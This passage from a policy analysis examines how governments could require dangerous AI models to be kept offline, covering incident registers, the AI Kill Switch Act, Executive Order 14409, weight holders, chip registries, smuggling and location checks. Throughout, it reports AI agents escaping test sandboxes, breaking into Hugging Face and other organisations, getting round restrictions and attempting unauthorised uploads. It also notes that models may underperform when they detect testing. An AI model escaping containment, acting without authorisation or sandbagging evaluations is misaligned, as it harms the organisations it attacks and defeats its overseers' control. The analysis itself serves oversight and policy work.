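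A company could have a strong financial incentive not to search its logs for breaches. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty for a breach is $10 million and that outsiders would discover one breach in ten on their own. A company that never searches faces an expected penalty of $1 million per breach, while a company that searches, finds the breach and reports it pays the full $10 million. Searching makes financial sense only if self-reporting cuts the penalty by more than nine-tenths, or if failing to search carries a heavy penalty of its own. With a strict penalty, which applies regardless of fault, the regulator wouldn't have to argue about what the company knew, but the incentive would remain.

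### What a public register would record

The international body proposed in the scientists' letter would keep a record of containment failures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), relies on press coverage and is dated 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed the breaches, although the first happened in April.

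Announcements of containment failures cluster between July and October, but many of the failures took place between April and July. The cluster largely reflects when companies started searching, so a reader of a register of these failures could easily misjudge the trend. A useful register would give separate dates for each failure, its discovery and its report, so that readers could see whether operators were getting quicker at noticing failures.

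A register of incidents would need to record how many runs each company had searched. Readers can learn something about how often isolation fails from three incidents in 141,006 runs, but little if the number of runs is unknown. A developer with no entries may have had no failures, or may never have looked for any.

The public also cannot assume that the companies' announcements are complete. On 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked the company for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. He cited an OpenAI staff member who had told Time magazine that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company.

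### The argument that companies police themselves

The same events also support a reading more favourable to the companies. Anthropic searched its records although no victim had complained, and published the result a week after starting the search. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of records. That review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

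OpenAI had also caught an earlier problem itself. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff noticed that a model built for long tasks was getting round its restrictions during limited internal use. They withdrew access and restored it only after building new tests and a new monitoring system. This is how self-policing should work, without a regulator having to be involved.

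These examples are good evidence that the companies will repair a failure once they know about it, but weaker evidence about whether they will notice it. Hugging Face, a victim with a capable security team, raised the alarm that led to the reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google confirmed its three break-ins about four months after they happened, following an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI kept the Medicare breach from the Australian government for at least 29 days after documenting it. The repairs of July and August did not prevent the failure of 20 September, although OpenAI seems to have noticed that one much faster.

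On 20 July, OpenAI wrote in its post about the long-running model that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That same day, its investigators were discovering that models in a different environment had spent days on the internet and had broken into Hugging Face. The statement may have been entirely correct about the monitored model, but it did not cover the systems that OpenAI was watching less closely.

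After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that they did not establish an industry pattern. More cases have been disclosed since. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*, reported on 6 November that another internal OpenAI model had tried to reach the internet from its sandbox. A failure rate still cannot be calculated, because nobody knows how many breaches remain undiscovered or how many isolated systems were never breached.

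The known cases are probably not typical either. Records show whether four of the victims noticed the intrusion themselves. Hugging Face, which suffered by far the most extensive of these attacks, did, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not. If large attacks are easier to notice than small ones, small ones are more likely to be missing from the count.

The Canadian AI company Cohere says that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test, but failed because the sandbox had no route out. The test began on 23 October and the story was public three days later, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026). Cohere sells competing models, and some critics suspected that its method had steered the model towards the upload, so its account deserves some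 caution. If the account is accurate, the closed boundary protected outsiders and also helped Cohere notice the attempt, because the upload ended in an error that staff could see. In Anthropic's tests the connection worked, so the models' requests went through without such an error.

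## Which developers and which copies of a model the rule must reach

In its October test, Cohere ran a model from Alibaba in its own sandbox. An isolation rule that applied only to developers would have bound Alibaba, which had no control over the sandbox. Drafters of such a rule therefore have to decide which models are dangerous enough to isolate and which of the many people who hold or use a copy must keep it offline.

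### Compute, cost and revenue

Most proposals identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the number before training starts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and lets the European Commission designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk too.

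By a common rule of thumb, a language model's training compute is six times the number of weights it uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, so the rule gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 per cent of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. This estimate leaves out experiments and some later training, but those would have to use some 30 times as much compute to reach the threshold. A model can therefore have a trillion weights, and rank among the best open-weight models of its day, without coming near either threshold.

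Training also keeps getting more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, and a developer could reach it well below the training threshold. Developers can save more compute through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. A training threshold also doesn't count compute used after training, and a finished model often does better on a hard task if its operator lets it work longer or make more attempts.

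Lawmakers can set the threshold in money instead. The AI Kill Switch Act covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at the prevailing US price of cloud computing. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the price halves, the same sum buys twice as many, so the threshold in operations rises as powerful models become cheaper to train. The bill doesn't specify whether the government should use the price at the time of training or the current price. If it used the current price, a model that was once covered could fall below the threshold even though it was still as dangerous as before.

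A revenue test is easy to apply from a company's accounts, and it spares universities and small firms the cost of compliance. But revenue is only loosely related to danger, because a well-funded laboratory can train a frontier model before it sells anything, and a government laboratory may never sell anything. Which developers the test misses depends partly on whose revenue counts. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so the law's strictest duties apply to a large technology company even if its new model has earned nothing.

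### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as introduced, combines tests of cost and revenue to determine coverage. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after a serious incident. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would carry out the order themselves, since the bill gives the department no direct access to their servers. The bill does not require isolation, but an isolation rule would need similar coverage provisions and could inherit their gaps.

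The bill applies to a company only if it operates a covered system, offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use does not meet the second condition, and neither does one that publishes its weights and sells no hosted service.

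The revenue condition may also exempt new models for a time. If "such technology" means the individual model, the developer of a model first sold in February 2027 would be outside the bill until January 2028 at the earliest, because the model would have earned nothing in 2026. If it means all of a company's AI products, established companies would not get this temporary exemption. The text allows either reading, so a court or the department would have to decide.

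The secretary could correct some of this. The bill directs the department to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward, taking into account a system's capabilities and how its developer makes the weights available, so the dollar figures are only starting values. But the department could not remove the bill's exemption for anyone who operates a covered system, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so a university laboratory could leave a very capable model connected to the internet if it used the model only for academic work.

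The bill probably would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. A "covered incident" must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means probing a system for flaws as an adversary would. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models got out. That argument might bring the incident under the bill, but an unreleased model would still not be one that the company offers to others. An isolation rule would have to cover unreleased models and tests explicitly, because many of the known failures happened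 during testing.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue condition would lose a year's income from the technology in 25 days. But a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. That allowance is lenient but workable for a faulty shutdown mechanism. For an isolation rule, 30 days is too long, because a thief can copy a model over an open connection in minutes. The allowance would probably excuse the connections that Anthropic left open by mistake, because the company halted its cyber evaluations as soon as it started looking for problems.

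Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the bill for a different reason. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warns that companies would treat the legal standard as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop there instead of competing to be safer. The same could happen under an isolation rule if a developer with a certified air gap did not monitor what its models did behind it. But his objection depends on companies otherwise doing more than the law requires, and several did not check their own test networks in 2026.

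Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The bill tracker PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors up to 19 October, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted it passed before the session ended on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that some lawmakers wanted a kill switch but Congress had no clear consensus on what a final AI law should contain.

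### Tested capability and Executive Order 14409

The scientists who signed the October letter worry about a model's ability to attack computers, which compute and revenue indicate only roughly. A government can also test that ability directly. President Trump ordered a process for doing so on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

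The order directs several departments to develop classified benchmarks of advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. They may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. These steps are voluntary for developers, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence for developing or publishing a model.

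The designation also does not require isolation. The order encourages wider access by calling for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The government finished the framework in August, a White House official confirmed without describing its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The administration did not publish it (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covers. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models from US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). If that is right, the framework leaves out the models that are hardest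 to control after release.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the case for reviewing powerful models before release but objects to secret criteria. She points out that export rules for encryption long used published key lengths, so companies knew their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She suggests doing the same for AI by publishing a compute or capability threshold and keeping the tests classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published cyber test could help developers train a model to score just below the threshold. But an isolation rule needs a public threshold more than a voluntary review does. A developer has to know before it builds a cluster whether it must be offline, and a foreign inspector cannot apply a test that only the NSA has seen.

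A capability test can also give the wrong result. The score depends on the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow, and a customer may later give the model better tools. Further training can add skills after the test. A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

Testing also comes late, because a model can't be tested until it exists, and by then it has spent weeks in training, perhaps connected to the internet. The tests can be dangerous too, since the models that attacked Hugging Face did so while being tested. A workable rule would probably use compute to decide in advance which models must start out isolated, then lift the isolation for those that prove weak at cyberattacks. It would also need to let a regulator designate models that are unusually capable for their size, as the European Commission can.

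### Holders who are not developers

The rule has to bind everyone who can put a dangerous model online, including whoever holds the weights and whoever runs the agent software without holding them. Even a perfect list of dangerous models would not identify these people.

Cloud companies hold model weights for many developers. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, run in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google as well as on other companies' equipment. An inspector examining such a deployment would need both the cloud company, which controls the building and the network, and the developer, which controls the model, to cooperate. If the rule made only one of them responsible, each could blame the other for an open connection, much as the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor left no one checking.

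The case of that contractor, Irregular, shows why the software around a model matters. A tester may never hold the model's weights, because it can usually send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. But the agents can still run their commands in the tester's own environment, and in Anthropic's case that environment was online. The Kill Switch Act's definition covers a company that operates a system incorporating a covered model. But a testing startup is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from such a system, so the revenue condition would exclude it.

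Some customers hold private copies of a model on their own premises. Google has offered its Gemini models this way since 2025, including on air-gapped systems, which suits banks and intelligence agencies that cannot send their data outside. Each installation adds another group of staff who might connect the model to an outside network or copy its weights. A developer can encrypt the weights so that they open only on approved chips. This makes copying harder, but the protection depends on the chips' security.

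Private copies have leaked before. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Neither model was dangerous by the standards of 2026, but both cases show that a single trusted recipient can make a private model public.

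A thief can also take the weights directly from the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a system that holds them, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. An air gap blocks many of the remote methods, so an isolation rule would make theft harder as well as contain the model. The rule would not contain copies stolen before it took effect, and it would do little to stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard disk.

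Investigators can identify an exact copy of a model by comparing its file's digital fingerprint with the original's, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Holders change weights for ordinary reasons, such as compressing a model or training it further on their own documents. The rule should therefore extend to any model derived from a covered one. To recognise a derived model, an inspector would need access to the suspect model to compare its behaviour or weights with the original's.

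### Models that anyone can download

Nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model. A website may count downloads, but one person can download a file many times, or download it once and pass it on to a hundred others. The developer is not notified when a copy starts running and cannot stop it.

The developer cannot recall the file once people have downloaded it. It can delete its own page and ask other websites to do the same, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak, but this does not remove copies on private disks. People also share large files through networks such as BitTorrent, where downloaders can supply pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. The developer can change the licence or publish a safer version, but people who have the old file can keep using it. They can also train the model a little further so that it stops refusing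 harmful requests, which usually costs very little compared with the original training.

Published models have trailed the best closed ones by months. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months in December 2025. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, compared the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with American ones and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. The lag in cyber skills may therefore be longer than the average.

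Such estimates go out of date quickly. A year before it estimated a lag of three months, Epoch AI had used another method and estimated about a year. If a lag of three to eight months still applied, a model as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 would become available for anyone to download between October 2026 and March 2027. The date could be later, because the attack involved an unreleased model and these estimates usually measure the lag from one model's release to another's.

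A government's only good opportunity to apply an isolation rule to an open-weight model is before the developer publishes it. It could forbid publication above some level of tested capability. Supporters of open models would rightly object that this concentrates power in a few companies and deprives defenders of tools they can study and run themselves. The alternative is to make everyone who downloads the model responsible for keeping their copy offline. That would create a legal basis for punishing someone whose copy caused harm, but inspectors could not visit every downloader. American policy currently does neither. Executive Order 14409 does not authorise compulsory approval before publication, and the Kill Switch Act as introduced would not cover a company that publishes weights without hosting the model.

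### A frontier-sized model on one server

Unlisted holders of a model may be hard to find through the equipment they need, because a holder who only runs a finished model may need just one server.

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K2, takes up 1,050 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 8 bits. A standard server has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. The whole model therefore fits on one server, with 78 gigabytes left for the text it is processing. Holders of the weights can often compress them to 4 bits each with a modest loss of quality, which reduces the model to 525 gigabytes and lets it fit on four chips.

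The server draws about 10 kilowatts when busy, roughly as much as four electric kettles. The largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and a 300-megawatt site could power 30,000 such servers, ignoring cooling. Detection methods that look for large sites would therefore miss a single server. At the rental price used earlier, eight chips cost $20 an hour.

At the speed assumed above, the same eight chips would need about 30 years to train Kimi K2, which took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and nearly a thousand years to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A threshold based on training therefore applies to the stage that only a few organisations can afford, while the finished file can go to anyone with one server.

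The server in this example cannot serve many users at once, because the text of each conversation or agent takes up part of the spare 78 gigabytes. An attack by hundreds of agents working in parallel for days would take many more servers. The best closed models may also be much larger than a trillion weights, since their developers rarely publish the sizes. Someone who wants to run a business on a stolen model would therefore need enough equipment that somebody might notice, but someone who wants to break into one hospital may not need that much.

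### The arithmetic of universal compliance

With so many holders, a rule can fail even if each of them is quite reliable. If 20 holders each have a 95 per cent chance of complying, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. If each holder's chance is 99 per cent, the chance that all comply rises to 82 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of holders.

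| Holders | Each complies with 95% probability | Each complies with 99% probability | Each complies with 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

For an enforcer to be 95 per cent sure that all 20 holders will comply, each would need a more than 99.7 per cent chance of complying. The chance of a failure also grows over time. If each holder has a 99 per cent chance of complying in a single year, 20 holders have a 37 per cent chance of getting through five years without a failure, the same as 100 holders in one year.

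Real failures are often connected. If all 20 holders depended on one contractor that was 95 per cent reliable, and made no mistakes of their own, the chance of full compliance would be 95 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if failures were independent. The expected number of violations would still be one, but it would come from a 5 per cent chance that all 20 holders failed together. Inspecting shared suppliers is therefore an efficient use of an enforcer's time. The 36 per cent figure also assumes that every holder is trying to comply. A thief is very unlikely to comply, and one such holder brings the chance of full compliance close to zero.

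How much a rule helps when some holders ignore it depends on how dangerous one connected model is. Suppose that each holder with a connected model has a 2 per cent chance of a serious escape in a year. With 20 of them online, the chance of at least one escape is 33 per cent. If 19 comply, it falls to 2 per cent, so the rule removes most of the danger even though one holder ignores it. But if each holder's chance is 90 per cent, getting 19 offline lowers the overall risk only from near certainty to 90 per cent. Judging by the accidents of 2026, the risk seems closer to the lower figure, since break-ins were very rare among the runs that Anthropic searched. More capable models could move it towards the higher one.

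Partial compliance can also give software companies time to find and repair flaws. If the leading developers keep their newest models offline, everyone else has to wait for open-weight models to catch up. Estimates from late 2025 suggest this would take three to eight months for each new level of capability, and software companies can use isolated copies of the newest models for repairs in the meantime. The benefit disappears if one leading developer keeps its newest models online.

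The gain is smaller still if customers switch suppliers. If 19 of 20 companies disconnect their models, the twentieth can take over their online business, and the number of connected agents may hardly fall. A high revenue threshold makes switching easy, because a large developer's customers can move to a small host that runs an open-weight model and falls outside the rule.

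## Finding computers that nobody has declared

A holder who plans to ignore an isolation rule will not report its computers, so the enforcer has to find them. It can track AI chips from the factory to their buyers, or look for the buildings where the chips are running. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking the chips, because few companies make them, secret data centres may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

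Most search methods work less well as sites get smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the methods for sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), while 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The table's size limits for suppliers, electricity records and images follow from the paper's analysis and assume that the operator is not trying to hide.

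| Method | What goes in | What it shows | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registries | Factory output, sales records, owners' declarations | Who bought a chip | At any size, if someone resells or moves the chip without reporting it |
| Data-centre suppliers | Orders for cooling and power equipment | Who is building a large site | Below about 5 to 10 MW |
| Electricity records | Utilities' meter readings | A large, steady load | Below about 10 MW |
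| Satellite and infrared images | Pictures of buildings and their heat | Cooling plant, and whether it is running | Below about 10 MW |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Reports from staff and agents, intercepted messages | Possibly the site's location and purpose | When very few people know of the site |
| Cloud providers' customer checks | Identity and ownership documents | Who is renting chips | Below about 750 H100s, the licensing threshold in a US rule of November 2026 |
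| Location checks | Signed replies from chips | A maximum distance from a known server | At any size, if the chip does not answer |

### Following chips from the factory

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and record every later sale or move. Registration is easiest to start at the factory, because so few companies are involved. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore count nearly every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the registry to keep working even if the rule has to cover very small sites, because it tracks each chip individually. China's own chips are the main exception. US officials estimated that Huawei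 could make up to 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and inspectors could count those only with China's consent.

Chips sold before the registry began are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. The enforcer can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers sites holding only 15 per cent of the chips, although Epoch was looking only for large sites.

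The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. In *Plan A*, its proposal for a deal between the United States and China, it estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records should lead to the others. The remaining 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, enough for nearly 38,000 eight-chip servers. A reader's comment on a follow-up post, AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, quotes the group as estimating that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. According to the post itself, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and the group remains very uncertain.

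### Smuggled chips

US export controls are a practical test of how well a government can track chips. Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's.

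Epoch reached this figure by estimating the flow of smuggled chips from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it added up every alleged diversion it could find in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that total for allegations that might be false or overstated, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, allowed for chips that buyers import without a dealer, and got about 700,000. The combined figure averages simulations of the two estimates.

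The estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two calculations agree fairly well, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because some cases, and probably some of the same chips, appear in both.

Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch's calculation for the Chinese side also follows the CNAS method.

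Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the compute on Epoch's list of alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors charged several employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. They allege in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it complies with export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

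As the Megaspeed count shows, an enforcer with a registry can compare sales with the chips on site and learn that about 50,000 are missing, but not where they are or whether anyone smuggled them. The enforcer can learn little this way about small buyers, because nobody visits them. In one of Epoch's cases, a broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch still lists the 2,400 chips as diverted and resold.

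Small flows of chips are visible only when someone records them. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, analysed Chinese procurement contracts covering six and a half months and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American chips, enough for seven eight-chip servers. Private buyers have no reason to publish such contracts. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Some sellers had told journalists that they used foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

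Smugglers have also deceived inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee in 2025 cites an investigation by The Information, which reported that smugglers who heard an inspection was coming copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. An enforcer therefore needs evidence of a chip's identity that nobody can copy onto a label.

### Location checks by signal delay

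Modern AI chips can supply such evidence. Each contains a secret number, called a private key, that it can use to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A signed statement about a chip's identity or software is called an attestation. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how these signatures can also help show roughly where a chip is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The method has worked in a demonstration with H100 chips.

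Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server is that speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and equipment adds delay. The limit has to be looser if part of the route could be a radio link, since radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second and could cover 1,500 kilometres in 5 milliseconds.

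A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. Suppose a company says a chip is in Malaysia, and the chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, too far for a reply that fast, so the chip cannot be there. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in China, or in Malaysia on a slow connection. Further servers can settle some doubtful cases, because the chip must be within the maximum distance that each server's reply time allows.

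Scher and Thiergart point out that the private key is the weak point. Someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark server, and that computer would answer in place of a chip thousands of kilometres away. Chips would need better protection against tampering before an enforcer could rely on them against a well-equipped state.

A valid reply proves only that whatever holds the key was within a certain distance at that moment. It doesn't show who is using the chip, which model the chip is running or whether the model can reach the internet. The chip needs a connection to reply, but its operator may have blocked everything except location checks.

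A chip behind an air gap cannot respond to a server outside, so the clusters that comply most strictly with an isolation rule would fail the check. The enforcer could put a landmark server inside the site and read the results there, but only if it already knew about the site. If a chip never responds, the enforcer cannot tell from the check whether it is properly isolated, broken or hidden.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to locate exported chips. According to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, the bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that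 the company could comply, but had put nothing in writing. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September that checking signals from the chips was the cheapest method.

In mid-November 2026, the Senate was considering whether to add the bill to the annual defence legislation. If the bill passes, it will help the government locate diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. This check could stop a smuggled chip from working normally, but only if the manufacturer had built it into the chip.

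Nvidia presented its location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that US officials could verify which chips the companies have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly half a per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch counted. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. Penalties would do little to deter a smuggler using a shell company that closes after one purchase.

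### Renting chips across borders

A company does not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them abroad and use them over the internet. Epoch left such rentals out of its estimate. US export controls had generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and the use was not prohibited.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, changed this with an interim rule on 16 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), anyone exporting covered chips to a data centre, wherever it is, now needs a licence if the centre will give companies from certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The threshold applies to one data centre or several linked ones. Operators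 already serving such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. Data centres must also check who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, and a national registry could be built on these disclosures. The US rule may need a stronger legal basis. Moran (2026) reported in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* that Nvidia would support legislation to authorise it.

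These checks could help enforce an isolation rule, because a cloud company knows who pays for each server and how much data goes in and out. But 750 H100s would fill about 94 eight-chip servers, so a data centre can rent out many servers before it needs a licence. A customer can also split its orders between unconnected providers or rent through a company whose real owner is hard to trace.

The US rule was also written to restrict access by nationality, which hardly matters for an isolation rule. A customer from an allied country who runs stolen weights on a rented server would pass the ownership check. A strict isolation rule would forbid running a covered model on any server rented over the internet, so the cloud company would have to know which model is running. If the customer encrypts its files and memory, the company may not be able to find out. Only two of the eight proposals for international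 AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include identity checks by compute providers.

### Looking for buildings

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat makes it recognisable from above. A 10 MW site has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Its 10,000 chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, which looks too small for so much cooling. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

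A 1 MW site uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100 kW site uses the same kind of outdoor units as nearly half of American commercial buildings. Because this equipment is so common, an enforcer can also learn less from its suppliers. A manufacturer will remember a customer who ordered cooling for a 100 MW site, but it has no reason to question an order for one ordinary chiller.

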